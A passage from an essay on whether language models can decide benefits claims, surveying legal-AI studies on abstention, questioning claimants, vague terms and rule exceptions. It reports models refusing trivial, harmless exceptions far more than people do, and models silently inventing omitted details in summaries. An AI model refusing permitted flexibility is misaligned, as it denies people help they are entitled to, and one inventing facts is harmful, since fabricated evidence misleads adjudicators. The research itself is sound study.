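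Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, now lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard measures both the share of tasks solved and the quality of the agent's questions, and it is unclear which of these the headline scores refer to. Both scores are well above the April results, when no model scored above 58 on either measure.

In legal work, cheaper models still often choose an answer when none of those offered is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models in October on passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to choose which of five short summaries stated what the earlier case had decided, or answer that none did. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct summary with one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a summary in 38 per cent of these items,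 GPT-6 Luna in 67 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81 per cent.

Demir also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong summary in only 30 per cent of the altered items, but rejected every summary in 26 per cent of the items that contained the right one. This is much the same trade-off as in Colorado. Demir used mostly small models on low reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models, but they matter for an agency that wants to process a million claims cheaply. The altered items also lacked a legal authority, not a fact about a claimant.

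Afane and colleagues have published their questions and code, but not the state's guidance, which is internal. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the same questions. The best current models would probably defer far more than 15 per cent of the time, but it is unclear whether they would still decide the cases with complete facts.

### Asking people and believing them

Once a system notices that a fact is missing, it has to get it from someone. To test part of this step, Magesh and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 46,000 examples based on past claims to suggest topics and draft questions for claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

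In 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the department had sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the department's. However, they rated the model's questions below those that the trial's adjudicators wrote unaided. Giving adjudicators the tool did not measurably improve their questions on average or save them time. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Even so, a small model from 2024 could draft questions that compared well with an office's ordinary work, and current models should be able to do this more easily.

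Because the claims were old, nobody answered the questions, so the trial could not show whether the answers would have given an adjudicator the facts needed. A claimant who is asked "Did you object to the pay cut?" can easily guess which answer would help their claim. That is harder to guess from "What did you say when you heard about it?", but the reply may be long and vague, and a model then has to decide whether it describes an objection.

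People without lawyers are likely to need such questions most. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that they may omit a fact because they don't know it matters. It also cites an experiment in which models silently filled in omitted details 41 per cent of the time. If a model does this while summarising an interview, the invented detail can become part of the evidence.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes this danger in police work. If a model introduces an error into a witness statement, a lawyer can later use the difference between the statement and the witness's testimony to make the witness look unreliable. The same could happen on appeal in Colorado if a worker says "I told my supervisor I wasn't happy" and the model records a formal objection. When the worker repeats the original words at the hearing, the employer's representative could claim that the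 story has changed. Keeping the worker's own words alongside the summary would make the error easier to correct.

The adjudicator may also have to decide whom to believe. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that case documents are often not enough to judge a witness's credibility, partly because they leave out demeanour and other non-verbal cues. This objection is weaker in unemployment claims, where adjudicators do much of their fact-finding through written questionnaires. Judges who hear asylum applicants in person also disagree widely about similar cases, so seeing the person does not guarantee good judgement. A model might compare a claimant's account with dated emails and payroll records reasonably well, but neither the Colorado experiment nor the trial tested this.

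SPEC treats a conflict over a decisive fact as a reason to gather more evidence. This is sensible at first, but the worker and the supervisor may both stick to their accounts, and there may be no email to settle it. If the system kept returning "inconclusive", the worker would go unpaid until the dispute ended. Someone has to choose between the accounts, or the agency needs a rule about who loses when doubt remains. Michigan's software had a bad rule of this kind for claimants who did not reply.

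## Do models read vague legal terms as people do?

Suppose the worker and the employer have answered every question about the pay cut, and the firm really was losing money. A model now has to decide whether the cut was "unreasonable". Judging the model's answer may be harder than giving one, because the standard is contested and there is no agreed answer to check against.

Some legal scholars think this makes testing hopeless. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argued that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded in *Generative Gap Filling* by constructing a ground truth from real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and language models to predict the term. Lay readers were right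 about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent.

This method works because the parties had written down an answer before the researchers hid it. Colorado's legislature never put a percentage in its test for pay cuts, so there is no written answer to check a model against. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. This is a concern for states that read "good cause" differently from their neighbours, because a model might supply the usual reading instead.

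### Four yardsticks

Without an answer key, a tester can compare a model with caseworkers, appeal decisions, a panel of experts or members of the public.

Agencies have thousands of past determinations, so caseworkers are the easiest people to compare a model with. But a model can do well on this test by reproducing an office's bad habits. A model scored against the decisions of Florida's case managers would do better if it punished Lakisha Williams more readily than Emily O'Brien. The score also needs to be compared with how often adjudicators agree with each other. If two adjudicators who read the same files agree on 80 per cent of pay cuts, a model that agrees with each of them 80 per cent of the time is doing about as well as a colleague would.

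Appeal decisions carry more authority, but they cover only contested claims, and the appeal body may have heard evidence that the adjudicator never saw. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ranked good reasoning above matching the court's result, partly because a model can differ from a court when a case is ambiguous. A model can also match results without reasoning. Three-quarters of the disability applicants who appealed eventually won, so a model that always predicted a win would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

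Experts can grade a model's reasons as well as its answer, and they would notice if it applied Wisconsin's law in Colorado. But they are expensive, so panels tend to be small. Experts may also overestimate how many people share their reading of a text, which psychologists call false consensus bias. *Generative Interpretation* (2023) describes an experiment on this bias in which both judges and lay people answered questions about contracts.

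Comparing models with lay readers makes sense when a court wants the ordinary meaning of a word. It is less useful when the law gives the word a special meaning, because few lay readers know, for example, that a Colorado adjudicator must consider the employer's finances. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models judging negligence gave more weight to what other people do than to economic efficiency, as lay people had done. Matching lay people in this way is desirable if the legal test is what the public thinks, but it is a problem if the statute tells officials to weigh something else.

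The two most detailed tests of models both use lay readers, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### Dogs, parrots and the purpose of a rule

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models apply rules as people do when a rule's wording and its purpose point in different directions. In one of their stories, a restaurant forbids dogs in order to stop pets disturbing the customers. Four people come in:

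| Visitor | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each visitor broke the rule. Other stories were about vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and shooting wild animals.

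The models might have memorised the results of earlier experiments. To check this, the researchers wrote new stories after the models' training data ended and compared the answers of 115 people with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. Wording and purpose both affected every model's answers, in the new stories as well as the old ones.

Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories but only 2.8 in the new ones, a difference the researchers had not expected. All four models shifted in the same direction. Nobody had published this finding before, so the models could not have copied it from published results.

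The researchers then tried cheaper models that an agency might use in bulk: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. They also varied the background instructions and reversed the rating scale. Across all versions, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.775. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

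These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because half the cases were easy. Suppose people rate visitors like Vicky 7, Louis 5, Paula 3 and Josh 1. A model that swapped the ratings for Louis and Paula would get every hard case backwards and still have a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings. The actual models didn't do this, since they gave the wording more weight than the purpose, as people generally do. But a benefits agency mostly needs help with the hard cases, and a correlation over all the cases partly hides how well a model does on those.

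Another experiment tested the effect of time pressure. People who must answer within four seconds lean more towards a rule's purpose, while people who have to wait 15 seconds lean more towards its wording. Telling a model about a time limit doesn't change how much time it has, so it shouldn't change the model's answers. It didn't change those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but it somewhat changed those of all four cheaper models. An irrelevant sentence in a claimant's file might have a similar effect.

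More reasoning made little difference. In 2026, Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Wording and purpose mattered at every level, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording somewhat less weight when it reasoned longer.

Kruse (2026) also found a close match when he had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a well-known survey about what counts as a vehicle. The model's answers did not differ significantly from theirs. But the survey dates from 2020, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. The new stories about parrots and service dogs are therefore a more convincing test.

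### Nine ways to ask about insurance

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and the question is whether that includes a GPS device damaged in an accident. An earlier study had collected about 30 people's answers to each dispute. The researchers asked the models each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the driver was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the options to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the driver was covered, or that the driver was not covered.

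The models were very inconsistent. Each of the 15 models judged 138 disputes under nine wordings of the question, and the judgement stayed the same under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the larger models, but it gave the same judgement under all nine wordings for only five disputes. For another 120, it gave the same judgement under seven or eight. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts.

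GPT-4 also matched people best. Its answers to the plain question explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought each claimant was covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human data, it predicted the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one case, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers sudden leaks of water from an "internal source", for example when a pipe bursts or an appliance breaks. Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her.

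Purushothama and colleagues warn that unstable answers allow "prompt shopping", where someone with a stake in the result rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending could do this unintentionally, for example by testing several prompts and keeping the one that approved the fewest claims.

### Why the two results differ

The results are closer than they seem, because the researchers used different measures. Nunes and colleagues report correlations, whereas the insurance study reports R², the share of variation explained, which here is the square of the correlation. GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. One team's worst result, which it calls close, is therefore about the same as the other team's best, which that team calls moderate.

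Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of models. Purushothama and colleagues wanted to know whether training on huge amounts of text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning, as some judges had assumed. They therefore chose mainly small open models with little or no further training, including GPT-2. Few agencies would consider using these. The nine wordings were also a harder test than a reversed rating scale, and people too can stumble when asked whether they disagree that somebody is not covered.

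The kind of case tested also matters. The restaurant stories isolate two factors and include many easy cases, while the insurance disputes are messier and probably closer to a contested benefits claim.

The problem is smaller in newer models. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording but still did not match people's judgements well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) also reports that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones, but still give some implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

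Judges don't match lay readers perfectly either. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study in which Martínez put questions from real American cases to judges, lawyers, lay people and GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 per cent of the questions, and Martínez concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should still hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when it is wrong.

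None of these experiments used "good cause", "unreasonable" or any other term from benefits law. The closest evidence is the Colorado test by Afane and colleagues, in which models got most of the complete cases right. But those questions had definite answers, so we can infer little from them about how models would handle claims on which experienced adjudicators would disagree. A model could also be good at deciding whether a GPS device is an accessory, which is mostly a matter of classification, but poor at deciding whether a pay cut is unreasonable, which requires a judgement about what employers owe their workers.

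An agency could test this fairly cheaply. It could give five adjudicators and a model the same 200 pay-cut claims, each with complete facts, and check whether the model disagreed with the adjudicators more than they disagreed with one another.

### Building a reading from past cases

An agency could show a model how officials have applied a word before, instead of relying on the model's general sense of it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, did this for 16 vague terms in Chinese law. One was "dwelling", which matters because theft from a dwelling carries a heavier sentence than ordinary theft.

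The ATRIE system searches a public database for judgments that cite the relevant article and use the term in the court's reasoning. A model discards judgments that mention the term only in passing and copies out the reasons from the rest. It then writes an interpretation that explains the term, gives examples of where it does and doesn't apply, and suggests what a judge should consider in doubtful cases. The 16 interpretations drew on 2,642 cases, or about 165 each.

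The researchers tested whether the interpretations helped by having a model decide new cases with and without them. In one case, a man had visited a prostitute at her house and then stolen from her. Without an interpretation, the model called the house a dwelling because it was a private living space. With one, it reached the same conclusion as the court, that the house was not a dwelling because it was used mainly for business.

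Over all the cases, ATRIE's interpretations raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 71.4 to 75.0 per cent, while interpretations by legal professionals raised it only to 72.1. ATRIE's gain is modest, and always answering "yes" would have scored around 67 per cent, because the term applied in about two-thirds of the test cases. F1, averaged over both answers, rose more with ATRIE's interpretations, from 61.4 to 70.9. Two legal experts rated these interpretations slightly less accurate than the professionals' (7.2 against 7.7 out of 10) but more comprehensive and easier to read.

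A benefits agency could probably do something similar with its appeal decisions, if it has enough of them and they give reasons. Colorado may not have 165 reasoned decisions on pay cuts, but it could pool the ones it has with decisions on other changes in working conditions. Removing the example cases from Luo and colleagues' interpretations lowered performance more than removing any other part, so even a few well-chosen examples might help.

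The main danger is that appeals are an unusual sample. In the Chinese database, cases where the term applied outnumbered the others by more than ten to one, perhaps because prosecutors bring only strong cases to court. The researchers corrected for this by using fewer of the cases where it applied. An agency could balance wins and losses too, but this would still leave out people who never appealed, whose circumstances may have been different. The agency would also have to give some decisions more weight than others. The Court of Appeals' ruling on the supermarket worker should count for more than a dozen decisions by hearing officers, but a summary of what usually happens could easily obscure it.

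If the agency published the result, claimants could read it before they resigned, and lawyers could point out its mistakes. Both would be harder if the reading existed only inside a model.

### One answer where several are possible

Even a model that matched the public perfectly might be doing something wrong. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) are concerned that when a term has several legitimate readings, a model will settle on one and so bypass the argument through which people would normally choose. They call this "ambiguity collapse".

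Their legal example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, in which an American court had to decide whether installing a trampoline in a garden was "landscaping". One judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a chatbot what the word ordinarily means. Landscaping could mean making land look attractive, maintaining its plants or altering it in any way, and the trampoline fits some of these meanings better than others. If a model answers only "yes", its answer favors some meanings over others without showing that there was a choice.

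The pay-cut claim has the same problem. "Unreasonable" could mean that a worker should not have to put up with the cut, or that the employer's situation did not justify it. A model might write that the cut was unreasonable because 29 per cent is a substantial loss. That sounds like a finding of fact, but it relies on the first reading and leaves out the failing business. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling" because the decision presents a value judgement as a neutral description.

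Caseworkers also give one answer when they grant or deny a worker benefits, and they rarely explain at length what they took "unreasonable" to mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle the meaning of vague terms all the time, but they think models differ in three ways. One model can apply the same reading to an enormous number of cases, people tend to treat its answer as final, and it usually works outside the procedures that let others challenge an official's interpretation.

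The point about procedures is weaker for benefits than for a chatbot, since a claimant could appeal against a model's determination just as they can against a caseworker's. The point about scale is stronger, because a reading may look so settled when one model applies it to every claim that nobody thinks to challenge it. If thirty adjudicators read "unreasonable" differently, their conflicting decisions give lawyers and appeal bodies a reason to notice the question.

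A model can also be asked for more than one reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing rival interpretations side by side, with brief reasons for each. They also describe a content moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the post to a person if the verdicts differ. This makes use of the instability that Purushothama and colleagues found, because a claim whose result depends on the wording of the prompt is probably a close case.

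In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) ran each of their questions through GPT-3.5 a hundred times. They used the spread of answers because they considered it better evidence of meaning than a single "best" reply.

The spread of a model's repeated answers can understate how much people disagree, though. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted its settings to try to match the variation in people's answers. A model might therefore call a pay cut unreasonable 98 times in 100 when a third of adjudicators would disagree. Asking the model for the best argument on each side seems safer than counting its repeated answers.

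These methods address much of the complaint that models don't show alternative readings. They don't determine which reading should apply, so someone with the authority to choose must still do so.

### When principles conflict

Listing the relevant considerations does not settle a decision either, because they can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in chatbot training, where developers often use pairs of replies labelled with the one people preferred. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which reply each principle favoured. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so whoever chose between them had to put one principle above another.

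For any two principles, A and B, the researchers calculated

priority of A over B = conflicts decided in favour of A / all conflicts between A and B

They combined these figures into a ranking of all the principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. They then asked several models which replies they preferred, and compared each model's ranking with the one implied by people's choices. They measured the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings ordered differently, so a random ranking would score about 50 per cent.

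On a dataset from Anthropic, GPT-4o differed from people on 35 per cent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 per cent. On a second dataset, they differed on 25, 22 and 16 per cent respectively. People and models can therefore apply the same list of principles with quite different priorities, and the list does not show which priorities a model has.

These figures are rough because GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged which reply each principle favoured. People's choices were also an imperfect benchmark. In the first dataset, when every principle that favoured either reply favoured the same one, people still chose the other 29 per cent of the time. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones may rank the principles differently.

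Colorado's test for pay cuts has the same structure, since it lists matters to consider and gives them no weights. The state could use Buyl and colleagues' method to measure the weights a model uses. It could write 100 claims in which a severe cut favours the worker and a failing business favours the employer. If the model found 80 of the cuts unreasonable, severity would have a priority of 0.8 over the employer's finances. The state could also give the claims to its adjudicators and calculate their priority. If the two figures were far apart, it could decide which it preferred and write that priority into its guidance.

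## Will models depart from a rule that gives a harsh result?

Sometimes everyone agrees on the facts and on what a rule means, and the result still seems harsh. If Colorado replaced "unreasonable" with a cut of at least 30 per cent, the worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25 would miss out by 50 cents an hour. The adjudicator might then want to make an exception.

### Flour, pizza and food stamps

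*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested whether models make exceptions as readily as people do. The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has told you to pay no more than $10. Each scenario had six versions, and in this one the price of the flour ranged from $10.01 to $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to one version of every scenario and explained their answers, so about 50 people saw each version.

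The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including o1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For each version they calculated

refusal rate = refusals / (refusals + exceptions granted)

People were lenient when the breach was tiny or the other person was not to blame. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent bought it. A shop only took back shirts in their original condition, but 72.7 per cent refunded a customer whose shirt had arrived torn. People became stricter as the breach grew. For a pizza chain that delivered within ten miles, 59.6 per cent approved an order from a hundredth of a mile outside the limit, but 90.6 per cent refused one from 15 miles outside it.

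The models mostly refused, however small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. OpenAI's o1, for example, refused to refund the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition.

In one scenario, set in a welfare office, a family can get food stamps the same day if its gross monthly income is $150 or less, but otherwise may have to wait up to 45 days. When the family's income was $151, 79.1 per cent of people would have provided the benefits at once. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did.

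The human answers are a rough benchmark. People were stricter with a family on $201 than with one on $226, probably by chance in a small group. DiSorbo and colleagues then reordered the versions so that people's refusal rates fell from each one to the next, which makes people look more systematic than they were. The reordering doesn't affect the comparison between people and models on any single version. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals may keep closer to a policy.

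### What made the models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues first tried telling four of the models to reason within an ethical framework: consequentialism, which judges an act by its results; deontology, which judges it by duties; or virtue ethics, which judges it by character. This made little difference. Under consequentialism, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour at $10.01, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Under virtue ethics, it refused on the grounds that the purchase could be a minor breach of integrity.

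Step-by-step reasoning slightly narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. The number of versions on which they differed significantly also fell, from 60 to 51, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The researchers asked each question only ten times with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 1,000 times without it, and real differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

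Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. In one version the examples contained only people's yes-or-no answers. In the other they also included people's reasons, usually in fewer than twenty words. This table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
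| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned from only 50 explanations per scenario, while Gemini had all 303. The researchers concluded that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. GPT-4o's results support this, but Gemini did slightly better without the explanations. GPT-4o's figures are also hard to compare exactly because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for at least half the scenarios.

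The last row is the most informative, because a model that had seen only answers about flour, for example, had to decide about food stamps, bank loans and red lights. In the two rows above it, the researchers compared each model with the same people whose answers it had learned from. They also checked whether the models had simply become more lenient about everything, by shuffling the levels of severity and comparing the models' refusal rates with people's again. The match was closest with the levels in their true order, so the models had learned something about how much a breach matters.

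This transfer would both help and hurt a benefits agency. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o nearly always bought the flour, with reasons such as "It's only a penny more". That is a good reason to exceed a friend's budget, since the friend would almost certainly agree, but a bad reason to exceed a statutory income limit. A model that learned to reason this way about flour could reason the same way about benefits.

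Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to teach this distinction through instructions alone. Before deciding, GPT-4o had to identify the user's goal, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the consequences of following and breaking it. With these instructions, it gave the answer Khan wanted in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 when he asked a plain question and 15 when he told it to think step by step. For example, it bought a laptop for $1,501.50 on a budget of $1,500. Khan marked one answer wrong, a refusal to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, but he came to think that refusing was the better choice.

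A difference of three scenarios is small, and Khan chose the correct answers himself. Classifying the rule still seems useful. His definition of a hard constraint includes rules that appear inviolable for legal reasons, so a model that followed his instructions well should refuse to waive an income limit. An agency could make this step safer by telling the model which requirements an official may waive instead of leaving it to guess.

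### When refusal is the lawful answer

The welfare scenario does not specify whether the counsellor has any power to waive the limit. Officials usually have no such power, so the 79 per cent may have recommended an unlawful payment, and the models that refused may have been right. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions would have serious legal consequences. But they measured success in every scenario by how closely a model's answers matched people's, so a model that correctly refused the family would score lower.

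A good caseworker who refused would also look for another lawful route to benefits. The scenario resembles a real fast track in SNAP, which gives households benefits within seven days if they have less than $150 a month in gross income and little in savings. Households can also qualify if their rent and utility bills exceed their income and savings combined. A family with $151 a month may well qualify this way, so the caseworker should ask about the rent. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a model that would have looked for such a route from one that would have closed the file.

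Judges face a similar problem when the law requires a result they dislike. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, told the law professor Nancy Rapoport in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025) that in such cases, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result, and urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. A language model agent could similarly apply the income limit and send a note about the case to the officials who write the policy. If it handled a million claims, legislators would learn from those notes roughly how many families miss the limit by a few dollars.

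### Judges, students and GPT-4o

Lawyers call the habit of deciding by legal text and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences, formalism. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) separates the question of whether judges decide this way from the question of whether they should. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, have repeated two experiments on federal judges using language models instead. Their results bear mainly on the first question, but Posner and Saran also have strong views on the second.

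The first experiment comes from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the portrayal. Judges upheld the lower court at rates that differed by 45 per cent between the two portrayals. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

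Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, report the opposite result for 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same case. The students responded to the law and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that GPT-4o did the same.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited.

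Posner and Saran think this counts against GPT-4o. They believe human judges are good at the job partly because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also argue that if experienced judges are better than students, a model that decides like a student is probably worse than a judge. In April 2026, Posner asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026).

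I doubt many people would, but the argument proves less than it seems to.

Judges may be better than students at managing a trial or testing a witness without being better at deciding which defendants deserve sympathy. Experience could also have made them more confident about acting on their likes and dislikes. Spamann and Klöhn describe the judges' response to sympathy as bias. The judges' written reasons didn't mention sympathy, so the less appealing defendant would have had nothing to challenge.

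### A car accident and the meaning of "error"

The second experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which had given it to 61 federal judges. The accident had links to both Kansas and Nebraska, and the judge, who sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, had to decide which state's law governed the claim.

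To decide which state's law governs an accident, Wyoming courts follow a rule that they apply the law of the place where it happened. South Dakota courts follow a standard that they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law. A South Dakota court should weigh each state's connections to the case, and the drivers' shared home is a good reason to choose Nebraska law.

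GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always gave the answer that Posner and Saran counted as legally correct, under both the rule and the standard. The judges were much less consistent, and Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. In a 2023 summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman add that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

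Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann before them, define an error as any departure from the law. They also warn that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A South Dakota judge who applied Kansas law to the two Nebraskans might have thought that the place of the crash mattered more than where the drivers lived. Their definition makes this an error, although the standard requires judges to weigh these connections. A Wyoming judge, who is bound by a rule, could not defend applying Nebraska law in the same way.

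The models' perfect score is therefore better evidence of skill at applying the rule than at applying the standard. A test on pay cuts would have the same problem if its answer key accepted only one verdict on a borderline cut.

It is also unclear whether the judges departed from the law out of mercy. An earlier version of the study, which Klerman and Spamann released in 2021, reports that many judges awarded an injured person full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic, and this had no detectable effect. Mercy is still possible, but the judges may have disliked caps in general or misunderstood which law applied.

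### Protection from prejudice and the loss of mercy

Formalism appeals to claimants who have reason to fear the official. A consistent formalist would have ignored the names that swayed Florida's case managers. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments shows that models would ignore such names, because a model can disregard an explicit appeal to sympathy and still respond to a name.

The harm from formalism depends on what the law allows. If an official has no power to make an exception, a formalist model withholds only mercy that would have been unlawful. But some provisions expressly allow mercy, such as Colorado's power to excuse a bereaved worker who drops out of treatment. An official who never used that power might not break the law in any single case, but would deprive grieving claimants of help the legislature meant to make available.

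A careful formalist should use that power, because the text makes the bereavement relevant. GPT-4o disregarded sympathy for the defendant in the war crimes appeal, where it was legally irrelevant, but in the treatment case the claimant's misfortune is one of the facts the official has to consider. The appeal is therefore weak evidence that the model would ignore a bereaved worker. A model might still treat the two cases alike and dismiss hardship even where the rule makes it relevant. The exceptions study gives some reason to worry about this, since most of the models refused to make an exception even where a friend or a shop manager would have welcomed some flexibility.

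Models also differ in how they treat rules and obligations. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports how five models advised people who could break a contract for a more profitable opportunity and fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. Advising people on their own interests is different from deciding a claim. But GPT-5 was also one of the models that followed the law in every version of the car accident case, so its strictness there does not seem to come from a general tendency to favour keeping promises.

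### Cases where the law leaves a choice

Criminal sentencing is a better place to look for lawful flexibility, because judges can usually choose from a range of sentences and must consider the circumstances. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries for testing models, and the results published in October cover 128 of them. For each case, models received the evidence, background, relevant statutes and some comparable precedents, and had to give a charge, outcome, sentence and reasons.

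Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One recorded what the court actually decided. A rigid one applied the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an ungrounded one argued from the story of the case on legal grounds that the record did not support. The researchers then calculated which of the three was closest to the model's outcome and sentence. Converted from percentages into numbers of cases, the results were:

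| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models, at the top of the table, usually came closest to the court's judgment. In 39 of their 53 misses, they were closest to the rigid judgment, so they still seem to lean towards formalism. This is clearest for GPT-5.6, but it missed only eight cases, and Gemini's misses were too evenly divided to show a clear lean. The three open models erred in the opposite direction. At a benefits agency, that would mean paying or refusing people for reasons with no basis in law.

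Tu and colleagues measured the direction of the misses with a score they call polarity:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

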